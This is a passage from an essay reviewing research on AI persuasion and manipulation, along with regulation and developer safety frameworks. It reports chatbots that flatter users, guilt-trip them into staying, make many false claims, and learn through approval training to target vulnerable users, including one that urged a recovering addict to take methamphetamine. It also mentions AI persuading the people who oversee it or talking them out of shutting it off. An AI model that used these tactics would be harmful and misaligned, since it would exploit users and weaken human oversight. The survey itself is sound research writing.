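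Influence can be systematic without being intended. Some orchids look and smell like female bees, so male bees try to mate with them and carry their pollen to other orchids. The resemblance spread because plants that fooled more bees left more offspring. Similarly, training can favour messages that exploit people if those messages earn more reward. People need protection from this influence whether or not the system planned it, so a sensible test is whether training or design keeps producing the influence *because* of its effect. The test covers the chatbot that learned to mention elderly parents but not the random message.

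Intent still matters in deciding whom to blame. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could look at the designer's or user's intentions, the product's purpose, or the effects that someone should have foreseen, as they do in negligence cases. Ben's employer might be negligent if it could have foreseen what a system would learn when rewarded for every employee who stayed.

### From data to influence

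The fear that AI will use its knowledge of people against them depends on a chain of steps. A system collects data about Ben, such as his messages. It uses this data to build a person model, which includes his worry about his father. It predicts how he would react to different messages it could send and chooses the one most likely to work. Ben responds, and the system uses his response to improve its model before it tries again.

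A model of a person may include passing moods as well as lasting traits. *Online Manipulation* (2019) notes that journalists found Facebook was letting advertisers target teenagers when they felt "worthless" and "insecure".

A simple calculation shows how much the person model could add. Suppose a charity has two appeals, one based on facts and the other on a story. Half its supporters donate 12 per cent of the time after reading the facts and 8 per cent after the story, and the other half do the reverse. If the charity sends everyone the same appeal, 10 per cent donate. If it always knew which appeal suited each person, 12 per cent would. If it guesses correctly 65 per cent of the time, which is about how often AI can tell which of two people scores higher on a trait, the figure is

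0.65 × 12 + 0.35 × 8 = 10.6 per cent.

Now suppose the facts work better on everyone. The charity should then send everyone the facts, and even a perfect model of each person would add nothing. Personalisation, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, therefore helps only if the model is accurate and people also differ a good deal in what persuades them.

### Whether personal data makes AI more persuasive

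Early results conflicted on whether tailoring messages to people makes them more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found across studies with 1,788 participants in all that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than messages that did not use a profile. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in the same year that political messages fitted to people's demographic details were no more persuasive than general ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stressed that they had tested one model and one way of prompting it, so better systems might do more with personal data.

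The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from live debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after.

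When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when the opponent was a human without them. In cases where one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64 per cent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. The facts did not detectably help human opponents.

This does not prove that the facts helped GPT-4, because that requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected a calculation error in September 2026. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) estimates that personal data raised the odds by 49 per cent, with a plausible range from a 3 per cent reduction to a 128 per cent increase. The experiment was too small to tell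 whether the data helped a lot or not at all.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes a far larger test. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers tried several ways of using personal data. In the simplest, they gave the model the person's initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, they trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age, party and ideology.

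Across all these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points out of 100, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point. The effect is real but tiny, and poor data is unlikely to be why it is so small, since someone's own explanation of their opinion should be very useful to a person trying to change it.

The experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) have not overturned this result. Participants read six short appeals from cancer charities and could share out a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were general, and some were tailored to a different kind of person. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, the clear result was that appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person did worse. In the second, with 642, correct personalisation raised donations.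 A system that misjudges someone can therefore be less persuasive than one that makes no guess.

Personalisation also did little over a longer period. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. One version of the chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire the person had filled in, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had neither. People did not feel closer to the personalised versions or accept more impossible suggestions from them. On the first day they were less inclined to follow the personalised versions' advice, perhaps because it felt presumptuous. But these chatbots were meant to help, so the study provides little evidence about what one meant to exploit people could do with the same information.

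The research still has large gaps. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) argues that researchers should ask which kinds of personalisation work and by how much, since a system with personal data can always ignore it and do at least as well as one without. None of these experiments gave an AI system ten years of someone's messages and purchases.

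The studies also compare AI with and without a personal file when both can learn from the person's replies. If Ben types that he is worried about his father, a chatbot can use that without a file. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, although conversations also contain more arguments. The evidence therefore shows that having personal data in advance adds little, but not how much AI gains from what it learns about someone during the conversation.

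### What works better than personal data

In the same 2025 experiments, training and instructions made much more difference. In one kind of training, a second model learned from 56,000 earlier conversations how replies change people's opinions. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models whose weights are public. It made one small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from 2024. Predicting people's responses evidently helped, but the system could predict them by learning what works in general, without a profile of the individual.

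The models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to people's moral values was less effective than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Many of those claims were false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinion by about 16 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods are more likely a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded, because telling a model to make things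 up did not make it more persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could influence 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India in conversations about public policy, money and health. They gave the model a hidden goal, and in one condition also told it to use particular manipulative techniques. Gemini could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used those techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A company that monitored only how often its chatbot used them could therefore misjudge the chatbot's influence.

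### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The best comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders comes from four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the first three, people rated a British policy statement from 0 to 100, then had a typed conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI system that tried to change their mind. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

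The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

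| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was estimated to be more persuasive than any of the individual humans. Sam Altman predicted that AI would surpass people at persuasion before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and this has come true for typed conversations between strangers.

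The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters. So the AI was apparently no better than a champion debater at choosing what to say to a particular person. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Their belief that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

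In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity, but its staff may be better at canvassing face to face than by text.

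Most of the influence faded within months. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Changing what people think may also require different methods from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found that how well they changed attitudes was unrelated to how well they changed behaviour. In its second study, giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes and the worst way to change behaviour. In the donation experiment, the AI therefore used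 facts about what a gift would achieve, which earlier work had found to be effective. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change how much they gave.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these political experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject. A company that wanted to secretly influence its users would have to wait for the subject to come up, or risk raising it itself. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well such secret influence would work.

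The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

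If support for a $1,500 monthly payment counts as a vote, the eight weeks of covert argument moved the result by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a slight effect.

The 21 points are not directly comparable with the 13 points in the contest with debaters, because one is a share of voters and the other is a distance on a scale. The open conversation moved people by 0.49 on the five-point scale that Velez and colleagues used. A five-point scale has four steps, so 0.49 is about 12 per cent of its length, close to AI's result against the debaters. The covert campaign moved people by about 1 per cent.

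The main obstacle to covert persuasion was that the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even then, 40 per cent never saw one. When the chatbot raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw more of these brief arguments were not more persuaded.

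Timing explains some of the difference between the open and covert results, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. Among people who had an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, its estimated effect on those it reached was about two-fifths of the open conversation's. This comparison is less reliable because people's own behaviour determined who was included.

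On average, people in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would have more effect, but would probably lose more customers. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to raise the subject at most once in a relevant session, and the researchers did not train it to persuade, though a determined company might.

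A hidden aim is easier to pursue when the user brings up the relevant subject. Ben's employer has this advantage because Ben himself asks about the job. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs in the short term during everyday conversations about advice.

### Influence that nobody planned

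Developers can also unintentionally teach a chatbot to exploit people. Many train language models partly on human approval, by asking people which of two answers they prefer or by recording when users click a thumbs-up button. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that such a system has an incentive to win approval by any means that works. It can do this by flattering people or by sounding authoritative when it is wrong.

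In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues, including Carroll, trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour. One model encouraged a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the working week. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behave harmfully towards them, while treating everyone else properly. The person model made this targeting possible, because without it the system would have had to behave the same way with everyone. This targeting also made the problem hard to find, since a tester who did not seem vulnerable would see nothing wrong.

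A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas extravagantly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

Chatbots give more flattering advice than people do, according to research by Myra Cheng and colleagues cited in the review that introduces Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study. In another study by Cheng's group, talking to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict made people less willing to put things right with the other person. The participants still rated the flattering answers more highly and trusted them more. Developers who train chatbots on ratings will therefore tend to get more flattery, even if they don't want it.

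The problem may get worse when a model knows more about the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that models with personal information matched users' feelings more closely. Whether the information also made models quicker to give up an independent view depended on the role they were playing.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have a further incentive to manipulate users because they earn more when people stay longer. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six such apps said goodbye. In more than a third of them, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, such as by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many further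 messages, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. They also made people more likely to say they would give up the app. One of the six apps, designed for users' wellbeing, did none of this, so companion apps can evidently work without such tactics.

A guilt-inducing goodbye is not hidden, so the account based on covert influence does not easily explain what is wrong with it. Klenk's account can explain it, because the reply does nothing to help the user see whether she has a good reason to stay. The reply also requires little knowledge of her, since most people feel awkward about leaving someone who seems upset.

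People's attachment to a chatbot may depend more on how long they use it than on what it knows about them. In the five-day study, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, and at the same rate whether or not it knew anything about them. By the end they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues in which chatbots that sought a relationship affected how attached people became. Letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations did not make it more appealing, though people came to see it more as a friend than a tool.

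### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

These results concern systems far short of superintelligence, and people disagree about what they imply for one. They disagree partly about whether persuasion is more like chess, where a much better player nearly always wins, or noughts and crosses, where a careful adult can force a draw even against a superintelligence.

Several findings suggest that persuasion has a ceiling. World-class debaters moved opinion by only 3.6 points more than ordinary online workers. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. If that pattern continued, a thousand times as much would add 4.8 points. They also note that influential theories of communication imply hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded.

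Volume, which gave the AI its advantage over the debaters, also has a limit. At the average adult reading speed of 238 words per minute, someone who spent no time typing could read about 3,330 words in 14 minutes. The AI's six replies of 294 words came to 1,764 words, already more than half of that. Writing more than people could read would give a system no further advantage.

Unpredictability also limits personalisation. In the repeated survey that Ahn and colleagues used, people changed some of their answers from one month to the next. No model of a person's lasting views could predict those changes, however intelligent the system that built it.

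A superintelligence might have much stronger influence than the AI in the experiments, which had only a few minutes with a stranger, could only type, and mostly argued about policy. It might have years with the same person. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system that plans over a long period has more opportunities to manipulate, since it cannot get someone addicted in a single step but might do so over many. A superintelligence could also change Ben's circumstances instead of his opinions. It might find his father a carer who would be available only if Ben stayed, or arrange for his friends to hear the same worrying figures. Even if there is a limit to what arguments can achieve, it would not apply to these methods.

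Averages can also hide extreme cases. Con artists have talked people out of their life savings, and cult leaders have persuaded followers to die, though most people would have walked away from both. If only one in 10,000 users were that susceptible to an AI system, a system with a billion users would have 100,000 such people. The simulations by Williams and colleagues suggest that training alone can teach a system to find them. An AI system might also try to influence the people who oversee it.

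Nobody has tested either argument at the scale that matters. There does seem to be a limit to how far a single typed conversation can shift someone's opinion, and today's systems may be fairly near it. But that limit is much weaker evidence about a system that someone has trusted for ten years. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect they measured. Velez and colleagues saw no clear build-up over eight weeks, but their chatbot raised its subject only two or three times with the average user. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night gives it hundreds of opportunities a year to raise a subject.

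## Whether enhancement or other defences protect people from manipulation

Researchers have so far found that thinking ability gives people some protection against manipulation, but not a lot. If intelligent people were much harder to manipulate, enhancement would help with both arguments, by narrowing the capability gap and by making overseers harder to talk out of using the off switch.

### Whether able people are harder to persuade

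In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI system, that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the final conversations of the first two experiments, the AI persuaded people 84 per cent of the time.

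People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted a little better. Each additional standard deviation of this trait lowered the AI's success rate by 3.9 percentage points. Expertise in the subject did not protect people. Need for cognition differs from intelligence, but if intelligence protected people equally well, a gain of 5 IQ points, or a third of a standard deviation, would lower the success rate by 1.3 percentage points. Embryo selection might offer a gain of about that size.

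Confidence in a correct answer protected people more. When people had the correct answer but were only 50 per cent confident in it, the AI talked them out of it about 82 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent confidence, that fell to 60 per cent. Confidence in a wrong answer made much less difference. Solid knowledge therefore protects people mainly against falsehoods, which is the protection they need, but the AI still changed their minds more than half the time.

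Formal education may protect people less than one would hope. In 2024 Mubashir Sultan and colleagues pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether news headlines were true. People who scored higher on tests of analytical thinking were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but education made no significant difference.

### Reasoning fairly or defending a view

Psychologists often measure analytical thinking with the cognitive reflection test. In one of its questions, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the answer is five. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2019) gave the test to 3,446 people and found that high scorers were better at recognising false headlines, even when the headlines suited their politics. They concluded that people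 fall for false headlines mostly because they do not stop to think.

Dan Kahan and colleagues had reached a gloomier conclusion in 2013. They showed people the results of an invented skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse, compared with 107 and 21 of those who did not. Users did worse, since 75 per cent of them improved against 84 per cent of the others, but the raw counts can make the cream look effective. People who were good with numbers were more likely to get this right. The researchers also presented the same figures as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In that version, numerate people did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics, and they disagreed along party lines more than less numerate people did.

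Attempts to repeat Kahan's result have had mixed success, and bias is not the only explanation for the result. Someone with good reason to think that gun bans fail should look harder at a table that seems to show they work, just as a physicist would double-check a reading that seemed to break the law of gravity. Sultan and colleagues found some support for each side. Analytical people were better judges of headlines overall, but they also had a stronger preference than other people for headlines that suited their politics.

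A clever official may refute a weak argument against her own plan, yet be very good at finding reasons to accept an argument for it. An AI system could take advantage of this by agreeing with people. Jones and colleagues found that when the AI flattered someone in its first message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high. They did not assign flattery at random, so the flattery may not have caused the difference.

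### Warnings and feedback

A short warning seems to do more than any available enhancement. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with AI systems that tried to change their minds. Some first read a warning that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. Without the warning, opinions moved by about 8 points out of 100. The warning cut that change by 48 per cent, with a plausible range of 37 to 60 per cent. Telling people which side the AI would take did not detectably add to the protection.

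The warning barely affected people's trust in AI in general, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it also makes people resist good advice. Participants also read the warning immediately before the conversation, and a notice that people have scrolled past every day for years may have much less effect.

Knowing that an adviser is an AI seems to offer little protection. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues did not tell people whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those who had talked to an AI, 94 per cent correctly identified it afterwards, yet the AI had persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for human advisers. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. This is useful for other reasons, but Orchinik and Rand's result suggests that a warning about the chatbot's possible motives would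 protect people better.

Feedback also helps. In another of the experiments, an AI argued for four wrong answers in a row, then tried to talk people out of a correct answer they had been confident in. It succeeded 48 per cent of the time when people had not been told the correct answers to the earlier questions, and 21 per cent when they had. The conversations alone did not teach people that the AI was unreliable. Ben, who asked his employer's chatbot about a job in another city, may never get such feedback, because he will not see how the other job would have turned out.

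Limits on memory and personal data would have a narrower use. A file on each person adds less than a point to the effect of a single political conversation, so banning such files would hardly weaken a persuasive chatbot. But the limits would make it harder for a system to work out over several months which users are vulnerable, or to wait until a user is having a bad week. A chatbot that deletes conversations after a month could not connect what Ben said about his father in March with his question about the job in June, but it could still respond if he mentioned his father again. Users would also lose the convenience of a chatbot that remembers them.

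### Whether implants would help or harm

A manipulator learns from how people respond, and an implant could give it much more to learn from. If Ben's chatbot could read the unexpressed feelings that Jiang thinks implants may pick up, it could detect a flash of guilt before Ben typed anything and adjust its next sentence.

Brain stimulation could change the judgment a person needs to resist influence. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease whose brain stimulator let him move but made him manic. His doctors considered him able to make decisions about his treatment only when the stimulator was off, which left him bedridden. They switched it off to ask him, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors wanted only to treat his movement, and they could see what had gone wrong. Users and their doctors might not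 notice a subtler change, such as the user becoming slightly more trusting.

An implant might also protect its user, for example by detecting that she is exhausted or agitated and suggesting that she postpone a decision. But a manipulator would look for the same moments, so the protection would depend on who else could read the implant's signals.

### Rules for neural data

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that it covers devices from design to disposal and is not legally binding, though UNESCO asks governments, researchers and companies to consider its provisions. Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025) reports that it contains more than 100 recommendations and defines "neural data" as a new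 category that needs protection. It also addresses the possibility of companies marketing to people in their dreams. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) notes that the protections extend to other information that could reveal mental states.

Binding laws are patchier. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data that its headset had collected from a former senator. In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025.

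The American definitions leave gaps. Colorado's covers biological data used to identify someone, so it may not cover a company that reads a customer's mood from such data without using the data to identify her. California's excludes anything inferred from nonneural information, so it covers anxiety that a headset detects in brain waves but not anxiety that a chatbot detects in typed messages, at least under this part of the law. UNESCO's wider category fits the danger better, since a manipulator can use knowledge of someone's mental state however it was obtained.

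### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also aim to materially distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. A parallel ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

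The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company cannot escape it just by showing that its system learned to manipulate people without anyone planning it. The European Commission's guidance, published the same month, supports this reading. It also says that significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and that transparent persuasion remains lawful if it respects people's autonomy.

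The ban probably would not help Ben. The chatbot changed his decision by leaving out the most important fact, but a court might not consider missing a better job significant harm. The Act separately forbids employers to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety purposes. The chatbot inferred Ben's fear from typed text, which that rule does not cover, according to the guidance.

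Enforcement began slowly. Regulators could not issue fines under the Act until August 2025, and by then many countries had not appointed the authorities responsible. In the meantime, some regulators relied on older law. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025 for breaches that included processing users' data without a proper legal basis.

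### AI developers' own thresholds

Google and OpenAI treat manipulation differently in their safety rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches that level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely. Google must then produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and review it internally before releasing the model to the public. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

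Google DeepMind (2026) tests its models' influence on human participants. The manipulation chapter of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent testing. But Google still decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's rules, criticises their limited external accountability.

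OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version had tracked it alongside hacking and weapons of mass destruction. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected strongly, arguing that tracking persuasion had been one of the framework's best features. A safety researcher who spoke to Fortune (2025) found the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk such as chemical weapons.

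OpenAI's documents have since covered manipulation again, but less strictly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in Europe and California, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It defines levels of danger for the other three but not for manipulation, which OpenAI says may be best addressed by monitoring models after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, but because of a model's hacking ability, not manipulation.

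Monitoring can catch a propaganda campaign that runs thousands of accounts. It is less suited to catching a chatbot that influences each user slightly in private, because no single conversation looks alarming. A threshold has a different weakness, because it covers what a model *can* do but not what it will do when asked. The research organisation FAR.AI tests this by asking models to persuade people of extreme or harmful views. Its follow-up study, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse, even though Google is the company with the threshold.

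Both companies also describe manipulation mainly as something people might use a model to do. Hinton's example, in which the model itself talks someone out of turning it off, fits better under their rules on loss of control.

### An adviser that warns its user

Ben could have had his own AI system, which might have read the chatbot's answer and told him that his employer ran the chatbot, that every figure supported the same choice, and that the new employer allowed two days a week of working from home. Such an adviser could keep up with a persuader that writes 300 words at a time, which Ben cannot do, however intelligent he is.

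The adviser would need to be very accurate to be worth listening to. Suppose one in 100 messages Ben receives is manipulative, and the adviser catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 messages, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. About 85 per cent of its warnings would be false, and Ben would soon ignore them. An adviser that warned him only about major decisions would do better, because there would be fewer honest messages to flag by mistake.

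He would also have to trust it, and an adviser that reads all his messages is in an ideal position to manipulate him. A good record would not be enough to justify that trust. Jones and colleagues found that after an AI had given people four answers in a row that they knew were correct, it could talk 67 per cent of them out of an answer they had been confidently right about. Ben also could not rely on noticing its influence. In an Anthropic study that Wright (2026) describes in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, 86 per cent of participants followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had influenced their decision.

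The objection is much weaker against an adviser that points to things Ben can check. He can read the job offer himself to see whether it mentions working from home, so he doesn't need to trust the adviser about that. He would have to trust it far more if it just told him to take the job. It would also help if Ben paid for the adviser himself and ran it on his own computer, and if the law gave its maker a duty of loyalty to him like the one a lawyer owes a client. None of this would protect him from a fault that nobody had noticed, so he would still be wise to talk to his sister.

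### AI that helps people understand each other

An AI system that models people well could also explain them to one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part, mostly in groups of about five.

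Each member of a group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose the best ones. The members rated these and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to produce revised statements for a final vote.

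Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over the 50 per cent expected if the two were equally good. The human mediators were other participants, not trained professionals. Outside judges also rated the AI's statements clearer and fairer. Group members' views moved closer together after the process, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The revised statements took account of minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority view. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

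Later work has debated what such agreement means. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which they need not deeply believe. On this view, a mediator can succeed by showing exactly where a group disagrees, so that the group can vote or negotiate on that point. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an objection by the critic Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that rewards agreement may hide disagreements that people need to discuss.

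Mediation also takes people's time, because they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion continues. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would let far more people take part, but they might learn little about one another if only their representatives talked. The representatives might also misstate people's views, since language models still predict individuals' opinions poorly.

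The Habermas Machine predicts how each person will react to a statement and chooses one they are likely to accept. The persuasive chatbots in the 2025 British experiments did much the same when they drafted a dozen replies and sent the one most likely to change someone's mind. The Habermas Machine differs in its goal and in that group members could criticise its statements and vote on them. Suppose it finds two statements on a fuel tax that a group would like equally well, one slightly more favourable to the tax. A government that ran the system could tell it always to choose the more favourable one. Each group would still approve its own statement, and nobody would see the pattern without comparing the results of hundreds of groups.
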